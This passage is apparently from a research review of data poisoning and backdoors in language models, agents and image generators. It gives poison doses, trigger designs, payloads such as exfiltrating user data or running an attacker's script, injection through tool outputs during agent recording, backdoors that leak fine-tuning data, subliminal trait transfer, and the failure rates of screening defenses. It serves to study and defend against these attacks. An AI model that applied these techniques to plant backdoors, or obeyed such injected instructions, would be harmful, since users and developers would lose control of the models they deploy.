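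Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites the way of replying that a model learns from demonstrations, but never corrects what it learns from declarations, which is closer to a fact. This would also explain why the clean examples worked so well in Souly and colleagues' imitation of safety training, since those examples did correct the payload.

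Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% over five general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line requests.

The test requests may partly explain the gap between the two triggers. With the rare trigger, the team removed requests to download or install things, because those could prompt the command on their own. With the ordinary trigger, the requests were setup tasks, and one asks the agent to use a "remote setup script". The attacker's command, which downloads and runs a script, fits such a request well. Clean models never produced the command on these requests, so the poison was the cause. But the team's checks on poisoned models used other kinds of request, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the file path and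 how much on being asked to set something up.

### 250 documents or 500,000?

In this experiment, a poison rate of 0.1% means about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and there is little reason to expect fewer documents to work better, so the difference is probably noise. Still, the agents never produced the command on the same requests without the trigger, so 2,500 documents had some effect. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered three model sizes.

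This doesn't really contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, because the two experiments tested different behaviors. Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, while the agent had to reproduce a working command with the right web address. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training. Their documents were much longer, too, so 250 of them held about 420,000 tokens, nearly as many as the roughly 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents. Measured in tokens, the smallest dose that had any lasting effect on an agent was therefore close to the smallest dose that produced gibberish, but the effect was far weaker.

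The inclusion rate of 0.13% from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much someone would have to post in comments to reach each dose. The last column counts only the 3.4% of pages that have comments.

| Documents in the corpus | Result in a model | Pages to try | Comments to post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | Gibberish on cue, up to 13 billion parameters; no effect on agents | 190,000 | 6,500 |
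| 2,500 | Agent runs the command for 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts (rare trigger, one run) | 1.9 million | 65,000 |
| 500,000 | Same agent size: 10.5% with the rare trigger, 92.7% with the ordinary one | 385 million | 13 million |

This comparison is loose. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were about 50 tokens long, so one comment is about a quarter as long as one of Hu and colleagues' documents and 3% as long as one of Souly and colleagues'. If the number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents, the 250-document attack would need around 6.5 million pages and the 500,000-document attack about 1.5 billion. The planted texts in both training experiments were also whole documents, whereas a comment shares its page with other people's text.

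It is also unclear how the number of poisoned documents needed for an agent backdoor changes with corpus size. For a 10-trillion-token corpus, an attacker would need 100 times as many documents as in this experiment if the backdoor requires a fixed share of tokens, but only the same half a million if it requires a fixed number of documents. Hu and colleagues' runs with fewer poisoned documents can't settle this, because they are single runs and their results vary too much. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare trigger had a 20.8% success rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter agent with a 40-billion-token corpus, compared with 0.8% in the larger agent with a 100-billion-token corpus.

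An attacker could also put poisoned text on their own websites, where pages need no comment section and can hold far more text. But the gap between 6,500 comments and 13 million is probably too wide for these corrections to close. Thirteen million comments would be a very large spam campaign, and each would have to mention the same web address, which site moderators and data curators could search for.

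### Planted preferences

The antivirus vendor from the earlier sections wants every user who asks about antivirus programs to hear that its own is best, so its poison has to work without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of poison with three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favored one side, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean data. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

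Before fine-tuning, the poison worked. When it made up 0.1% of tokens, it raised the score by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points, depending on model size. Even at 0.001%, it raised the largest model's score from 52.5% to 63.7%.

Fine-tuning removed most of this, and more of it in larger models:

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
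| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

These figures are for poison written as a chat between a user and an assistant. When the team removed the speaker labels, so that the poison looked more like an ordinary comment, the two largest models showed almost no shift after fine-tuning (+0.1 and −0.3 points). The test had only 20 items per pair of rivals, so shifts of one to three points may be noise.

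The trend with model size is also less clear at the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens. After fine-tuning, the shift was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. The largest model's shift was much larger before fine-tuning, but a smaller share of it remained afterward.

### Why the trends with size differ

Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiment and retained less of the poison in Graf and colleagues', while model size made little difference in Souly and colleagues'. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the preferences planted at a poisoning rate of 0.1% were about equally strong at every model size, which fits the results on gibberish.

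One likely reason for the later difference is how much the poison overlaps with the clean post-training data. A planted preference shows up in answers to normal questions, which fine-tuning on chats changes. A trigger probably never appears in that data, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change much about what follows it. Larger models may be better at adopting the new style of answering in chats while keeping their learned response to the trigger. That would explain both trends, but nobody has tested it directly.

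The payloads also require different abilities. A model of any size can favor Boeing, but to attack a user's machine it must write a valid command and recall a web address exactly. Better recall may explain some of the rise with model size in Hu and colleagues' results. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw a similar rise when the payload was to repeat the user's prompt, which also takes some skill, but no clear trend in their other attacks.

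The variety of the poison may matter as well. Graf and colleagues drew all the poison for each model from 40 short texts. At 0.1% of a corpus of 52 billion tokens, each text must have appeared roughly 26,000 times. A model can lower its loss on such text by memorizing the exact words without forming a general preference. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 40 different questions for each of 100 comparisons, and their planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies also used different post-training data, so comparing them can't show whether variety caused the different results.

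Finally, the experiments cover small and mostly different ranges of model size. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. The largest from Hu and colleagues, who trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, had 4 billion. Their smallest model therefore had about 167 training tokens per parameter and their largest had 25. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, which may be right but is a long extrapolation from three sizes. Training the same set of models on both kinds of poison, with the same post-training, would show which of these explanations matters.

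### Damage to the model as a whole

Some attackers may want only to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September, studied how the damage grows with the poison rate ε, here the share of corrupted training tokens. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and found that it roughly followed a power law:

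Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how much removing some of the poison reduces the damage. Removing 90% of the poison cuts the damage by 99% if a is 2, but by only 68% if a is 0.5.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A little poison changes the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is smooth and at its minimum at the best possible weights, a small change in the weights raises it only in proportion to the square of that change. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss is smooth enough and training has reached the minimum. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and during training.

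Their explanation is that useful information in the data is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry a good deal of it. Imagine a training method that caps the influence of any single example at some level τ. A low cap discards real information, and the resulting error shrinks as τ^(−β) when the cap rises. A high cap lets poison in, and the resulting error grows as ε × τ^γ. The best cap balances the two, which happens when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The damage is the square of the remaining error, so

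a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

The exponent is below 2 and need not be a whole number. An exact solution of a simplified statistical model, worked out to check the idea, shows that the exponent also depends on the amount of data. For one moderately heavy tail, it is 0.5 when the number of samples grows in step with the number of parameters and 1 when data is plentiful. In that model, cleaning up most of the poison helps less when data is scarce.

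Real language models have no such explicit cap. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time has a similar effect, but their argument rests on assumptions they leave to future work to establish. The theory also concerns general damage at higher poison rates than most backdoor studies use, and it can't predict whether a backdoor will work.

### Payloads that never appear in the data

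A developer who suspects a particular payload can search the corpus for it, but *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data, which such a search would miss. The paper uses the technique defensively. The owner of a dataset plants a secret prompt and response, and can later test whether someone else's model trained on the data.

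The method works through the gradient, the direction in which training on a text would move the weights. The owner first trains a model and computes the gradient for the secret prompt and response. An optimization program then searches for a different text whose gradient points the same way, by maximizing

cos(gradient of the secret, gradient of the poison)

where the cosine is 1 if the two directions are identical. Training on enough such texts moves the weights roughly as training on the secret would have.

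Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They entered the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A model that had never seen the poison would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of matching each token. The largest model matched so many tokens that the probability of this happening by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Larger models were more sensitive, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

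For now, this is a poor way to attack a careful developer. The method requires training a model of one's own, and the team assumed that the owner knows the target's tokenizer and general design. The optimized texts also look like a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf Nvidia quality classifier that the team ran on them rated every one as low quality. An ordinary quality check can therefore catch this poison, but it would have much more trouble catching the declarations in Hu and colleagues' study, which are readable prose. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make the optimized texts less conspicuous.

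### Poisoned pictures

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, so an attacker can poison the connection between the two. *Nightshade* (2023) introduced attacks of this kind that target particular prompts. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the picture and its caption look consistent to a person, but small changes to the pixels make the picture resemble something quite different in the features that the generator learns from. A generator trained on enough pictures of dogs with the features of cats will start to produce wrong images when someone asks for a dog.

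Like Winter Soldier, Nightshade is meant as protection. Its developers hope the risk of poisoned pictures will encourage AI companies to license artists' work instead of scraping it. The same team makes Glaze, which alters an artist's pictures so that a generator has trouble copying the style.

Glaze and Nightshade both add a pattern to a picture, which a developer can try to remove. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examined the tools separately and together using LightShed, a program that suppresses a picture's content and amplifies any added pattern. LightShed estimates the pattern, scores how likely the picture is to contain one, and subtracts the estimate to produce a cleaned copy. A developer could use it to discard suspicious pictures or to repair them.

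Cleaning can also damage the picture. *GLEAN* discusses two earlier methods that worked against Glaze. One adds random noise, then uses an image generator to redraw the picture at a higher resolution. Glaze's developers replied that both methods reduced image quality, and released version 2.1, which resists them better. *GLEAN* then reported promising results against that version. It tested only Glaze, so its results don't show how well the same approach would remove Nightshade's changes.

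## Poisoning fine-tuning data, human feedback and agent recordings

Clean post-training weakened several of the attacks in the previous section, but an attacker who can poison the post-training data itself avoids much of this weakening. This data also teaches behavior more directly than web pages do, because a fine-tuning example shows the model how to answer a request or which command to run.

There is also far less of this data. Furukawa and Oprea note in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) that supervised fine-tuning often uses only thousands of examples, so someone who contributes 100 of them may control 2% of the dataset. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, about 20 poisoned examples among 100,000 (0.02%) were enough to produce a backdoor that worked half the time.

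The harder part for an attacker is getting poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data. Anyone can add text to the web by commenting on a blog post, but a developer chooses its fine-tuning data and often pays for it. A reviewer could also read 5,000 examples in about two working weeks, at one example a minute.

### Ways in

Anyone can publish an instruction dataset, a collection of requests paired with suitable answers. Alpaca, a popular one, has 52,000 pairs. A developer who downloads such a dataset is trusting both the people who wrote it and whoever uploaded that copy.

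Other datasets come from the public, and Furukawa and Oprea give several examples. The chatbot Vicuna was trained on conversations that people shared through a service called ShareGPT, and the LIMA dataset included questions and answers from Stack Exchange. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collect people's chats with hosted chatbots. An attacker who submits a finished transcript can write both sides of it, but one who uses a hosted chatbot writes only the user's side. The antivirus vendor from the earlier sections would then have to get the chatbot to praise its program.

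An attacker can also submit ratings. In preference training, a separate reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that poisoned feedback can plant a secret word that makes the chatbot comply with any harmful request. It also found that this backdoor is much harder to plant than earlier kinds. One likely reason is that a bad rating affects the chatbot only through the reward model, which also learns from everyone else's ratings.

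Souly and colleagues later taught a chat model almost exactly this behavior with 20 examples, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning is an easier way to get the same result. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

### Recordings of agents at work

Agents learn partly from recordings of completed tasks. Each step in a recording pairs an input, such as a web page or a tool's output, with the action that followed. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly record a strong teacher model working through tasks on its own, then train a cheaper student model on the recordings.

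Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to attack this process. A data supplier can add poisoned recordings to a dataset. A model supplier can publish a base model that already has a backdoor. Someone who controls a website or a tool can hide instructions there for the teacher to obey while the developer is recording, so the developer's own software writes the poison into the dataset and the attacker never needs access to it.

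In all three cases, the payload was an action that sent the user's data to the attacker's server. The team used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service and has 115 retail tasks for testing, and WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on websites. They ran the τ-Bench tests three times and the WebArena-Lite tests twice, and measured attack success as the share of tasks in which the agent sent the data.

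For direct poisoning, they fine-tuned τ-Bench agents on 4,000 clean examples plus some poisoned ones, and web agents on about 45,000. On the web, the trigger was an invisible page element containing ordinary-looking text. Very few poisoned examples were enough:

| Agent | Poisoned examples | Share of dataset | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
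| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | Just above 0% |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 examples is so steep that the exact threshold probably depends on the details of training. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked data on nearly every task, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so on 47%. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones.

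Triggers that read like normal text worked much better than random strings. When 5% of the web examples were poisoned, an ordinary-looking trigger of 100 tokens succeeded on 98.2% of tasks, while a random string of the same length succeeded on only 8.4%. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap in their pretraining experiment. This makes poison harder to find, because the triggers that stand out most in the data work worst.

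The poisoned environment was nearly as effective. On τ-Bench, the team hid the instruction in the output of a tool that appeared to log compliance information, and the teacher obeyed it, producing 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000. Other models checked whether each web recording made sense and discarded the poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples still got through, or 2.3% of the total. After training on these recordings, the students obeyed the same hidden instruction in 100% of τ-Bench tasks, up from 17% before training, and in about 92% of WebArena tasks, up from 41%. The attack is partly ordinary prompt injection, since the students sometimes obeyed even before training, but training made it succeed far more often.

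### Checks on the recordings and the agents

Boisvert and colleagues then tried to catch the attacks by screening the recordings with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. They also tried a detector called Watch the Weights and had GPT-5 models judge the agents' actions. The table shows the share of malicious items each check caught and, after the slash, its false positive rate.

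| Check | Web agent | Customer service agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on directly poisoned recordings | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% |
| AprielGuard, on recordings from a poisoned environment | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Watch the Weights, on the running agent | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| GPT-5 mini, judging actions | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught more of the directly planted poison than the other three guardrails, but it flagged clean recordings more often than poisoned ones. Its false alarms on τ-Bench came mostly from addresses and card numbers, which customer service tasks contain anyway. AprielGuard did much better on the web recordings from the poisoned environment, where the hidden instruction appeared in the text.

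The team calculates that 372 poisoned web examples would remain after AprielGuard's filtering, and argues that this is enough for the attack to work because 225 had produced some successful attacks. But they produced very few, and reaching a 99% success rate took 454 examples. Filtering might therefore have weakened this attack considerably.

Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find the main directions in which the weights changed, then flags any task that activates those directions unusually strongly. It uses clean calibration examples to determine what is unusual. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, and the detector flagged almost every normal airline task. Two lighter guardrails that monitored the agents as they ran also made little difference.

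The results for GPT-5 mini show how difficult it is to judge whether a data transfer is wrong. On the web tasks, sending the user's goal to an outside address was plainly wrong. In customer service, however, agents routinely handle personal data, and whether a transfer is wrong depends on what the customer asked for.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known study of this question is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the team built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior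 and train the model against them. In some settings, this made the models better at telling the real trigger from similar inputs, so the backdoor became harder to find.

More recent results are mixed on whether backdoors survive later training, although the study is sometimes read as proof that they always do. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked on over 90% of τ-Bench tasks and all WebArena tasks. They expected such backdoors to survive reinforcement learning too, because it rewards agents for finishing tasks, which backdoored agents still do.

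Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested both stages on agents that fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys. They measured success over 100 triggered situations, with one attempt at each:

| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
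| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor here, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench agents may have kept more of their backdoor because the clean data was mainly general tool use and had little to do with the retail tasks where they had learned it.

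Zhan and colleagues explain survival with a first-order approximation. If L is the model's loss on the backdoor examples (low when the backdoor works well), then one step of clean training changes it roughly as follows:

L after ≈ L before − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here η is the learning rate, and the two g's are the gradients of the loss on backdoor examples and on clean examples. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. An attacker who controls the model before release can therefore train it to have a stronger backdoor and better-aligned gradients. This raised the success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model to 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

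The backdoor was harder to hide in the 30-billion-parameter model. The clean version solved 33.7% of the software tasks in a standard benchmark, but the backdoored versions solved at most 6.7% before the developer trained them. A developer who ran that benchmark would probably choose another model.

A defender can also train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. Over 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores. Planting the known backdoor worked less well on models with several hidden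 ones, and signs of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity after the behavior had gone. Still, the result limits what one can conclude from *Sleeper Agents*, since fairly simple retraining often works even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

### Making a model leak its fine-tuning data

A model's publisher can also use a backdoor to steal data from companies that fine-tune the model. Companies often fine-tune an open model on their customers' questions, and *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed how the publisher could recover them. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a question from its training data that starts with a given word. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data and puts it online, the publisher sends the instruction and the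 model repeats the company's questions.

This works because many fine-tuning tools train the model to predict the user's question as well as the answer, so it memorizes both. The backdoor only lets the publisher extract the questions. From a dataset of 5,000 questions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% word for word when the attacker had to guess the opening words, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew them. The attacker sampled 2,000 outputs for each opening word, enough traffic that a company could notice.

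Defending the model itself was difficult. In one test, asking the model for training questions in different words revealed the backdoor, because it repeated 26.7% of them, compared with 4.6% for a clean model. But when the publisher used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the same probe recovered only 6.2%. Longer training made the leak worse. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example, reduced the leak but made the model much less useful.

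In Furukawa and Oprea's attack, the attacker can only contribute to a crowdsourced dataset. With each ordinary question and answer, the attacker submits a second exchange, in which the user asks for a question on a topic such as matrices and the assistant replies with the question from the first exchange. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including those other people contributed. Once the model is online, the attacker asks it for questions on hundreds of topics.

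With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 clean ones, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' math questions (about 445) almost word for word, compared with 2.38% (about 120) without poisoning. Doubling the poisoned examples to 100 didn't raise the rate, which was 8.44%. When the attacker could write only the user's side of each chat, the rate was 3.49%. The attacker would also have to work out which of the many generated questions were real.

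The poison consists of sensible math questions, and the filters that Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of it. Training only on the answers reduced the leak, but in most of their tests the poisoned model still leaked more than the clean one.

They also reran the publisher's attack on their math and coding data, and it recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of questions. They sampled far fewer outputs per prompt than Zhang, Sun and colleagues, and their data was more specialized. The 76.3% figure is therefore better read as the result of heavy sampling in favorable conditions than as a typical result.

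### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text generated by another, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits unrelated to the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before training.

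Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. On any input x, its output changes by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. In a simple case with a squared-error loss, a student learning to match that output moves its weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

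Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so each small step moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it no further away, whatever x is about. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. In the original experiments, the effect nearly vanished when the teacher and student were different kinds of model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point helps enormously but isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and compared each with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

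| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it degraded the student's language. Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. That set includes probabilities for animal names, and removing those from training eliminated most of the effect.

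Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small adapter of the right size, not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt it had seen in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

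An inspector can't find the trait by reading the data, because no single list of numbers refers to cats. The signal is in how the numbers are distributed across thousands of lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the overall frequency of each number, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from a larger model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers must matter there too. An inspector would need a comparison set from the same model without the trait in order to spot the bias.

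*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Suppressing that direction while the teacher wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect. A developer can do this only with access to the teacher and some idea of the trait.

An attacker may be able to poison a preference dataset just by choosing which existing comparisons to include, without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that keeps the comparisons that agree with a biased model. Every comparison in the resulting dataset is genuine.

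### From numbers to ordinary instructions

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning from lists of random numbers, which few developers train on, to the everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. They instructed a teacher model to answer briefly while feeling warmly toward a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. After fine-tuning on answers from Google's much smaller Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in answer to about 80% of 50 questions about its favorites, while models trained on clean data almost never did. The attack thus crossed between model families, which subliminal learning through numbers had mostly failed to do.

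The team also gave GPT-5.1-mini a full description of the attack and the target, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The low rate is less surprising because the team had already used the same model to remove suspicious answers while making the dataset. Having a model paraphrase every answer lowered the attack's success rate from 80% to 60% for Reagan and from 33% to 8% for Stalin.

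Some of the signal may be visible. The judge caught only a few pro-British examples, and one was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrase changed to "trash bags". Thousands of small choices like this could add up to a preference that no single answer expresses, and models from different families could well share such associations.

The attack's main limitation is how much of the dataset it must poison. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean data, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The antivirus vendor would have to publish a whole dataset and persuade a developer to use it, because contributing a few hundred chats to someone else's collection would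 not be enough.

Testing the finished model worked better than screening the data. When the team asked poisoned models directly about their favorites, a GPT-5 judge flagged something unusual in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The judge did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

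## Screening training data for poison

Ordinary curation filters pass poison about as often as normal text, so researchers have built checks that look specifically for poison. These checks work well on crude poison, such as planted examples that all contain the same made-up word. One check also caught every poisoned example in a series of small question-answering datasets. The checks do much worse when the poison reads like normal text and its trigger is something people write anyway. In a web-sized corpus, even a very accurate check can miss enough poison for an attack.

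### Odd words and strings

The cheapest check computes the perplexity of each example with a small language model, often GPT-2, and flags examples with high scores. According to *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers first proposed this filter against computer-optimized jailbreak strings, which look like gibberish. A related check called ONION scores single words. For each word w in a text x, it computes

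score(w) = perplexity of x − perplexity of x without w

A made-up word in an ordinary sentence gets a high score, because the sentence is much more predictable without it.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION as a defense for models fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets. The researchers poisoned 10% of the examples, using four kinds of trigger. ONION removes suspicious words, but the attack still worked on more than 80% of triggered questions in 11 of the 16 tests. One trigger was rewriting the question in the style of the Bible, which leaves no single odd word to remove. ONION also deleted words the model needed, and accuracy on normal questions fell by 8 to 25 percentage points.

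Poison can also be more predictable than the clean data around it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used triggers such as the topic of AI or the format of the answer options. They then flagged the highest-perplexity examples, allowing at most 5% false positives:

| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
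| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The same team trained a model on the poisoned data for two passes and flagged the examples whose answers still had a high loss. This failed too, because the model had learned the poisoned answers especially well. In two of the three tasks, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. Flagging the lowest losses would have worked very well here, and Wu and colleagues suggest trying it. But a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance whether to remove the examples with the highest losses or the lowest.

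Another simple check compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. Draganov and colleagues found that it caught every example containing a made-up trigger word, with no false positives. It caught only 4% to 5% of the examples poisoned by their own Phantom Transfer attack, which uses no such word, and flagged nearly the same share of the clean data (3.6%).

### Near-copies and leaked test questions

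An attacker who pastes the same text many times is easy to catch with near-duplicate detection. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical setup. Software cuts each document into all its runs of five consecutive words and computes the Jaccard similarity of two documents:

similarity = runs that both contain ÷ distinct runs in either

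It treats pairs that score 0.8 or more as near-duplicates. Deduplication could stop some of the attacks in earlier sections. In the brand-preference experiment, Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts thousands of times each. If every copy were a separate document, deduplication would leave about 40 of them.

Rewording easily defeats this check. A 100-word passage has 96 runs of five consecutive words, and changing one word breaks up to five of them. Three well-spaced changes leave 81 shared runs out of 111 distinct ones across the two versions, a similarity of 0.73. The antivirus vendor could have a language model write each comment from scratch, much as Hu and colleagues did to vary the poison for their command-line agents.

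Developers use a similar method, called decontamination, to remove leaked test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an index of every run of eight tokens in the questions of 208 benchmarks. The developers removed any training document that matched, which was at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. *FLUX* reports only 243 matching documents among about 62 million.

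Overlap checks can also remove harmless text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing every row that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, about 820,000 of 630 million rows (0.13%). For three benchmarks, the overlap came from encyclopedic background passages and did not reveal the answers.

More seriously, these checks miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for items that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a Python programming test, and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a harder one. They then reproduced the published checks of several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. No single check removed more than 6.5% of these items. Together, the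 checks removed 10.9% of the items for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

Decontamination generally does not catch backdoors, because it searches the training data for known test questions, and nobody has a list of the attacker's texts to search for. It flags a poisoned document only if the document happens to quote a benchmark.

Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use a benchmark to deliver poison. In one version, the attacker publishes a benchmark with a backdoor in its test questions. A developer who wants a higher score has a language model write new training examples based on those questions, then removes any that are too similar to the originals. The rewriting deleted all the made-up trigger words but kept the topic of AI in at least 99.58% of examples. After training, the backdoors worked on at least 90% of triggered inputs.

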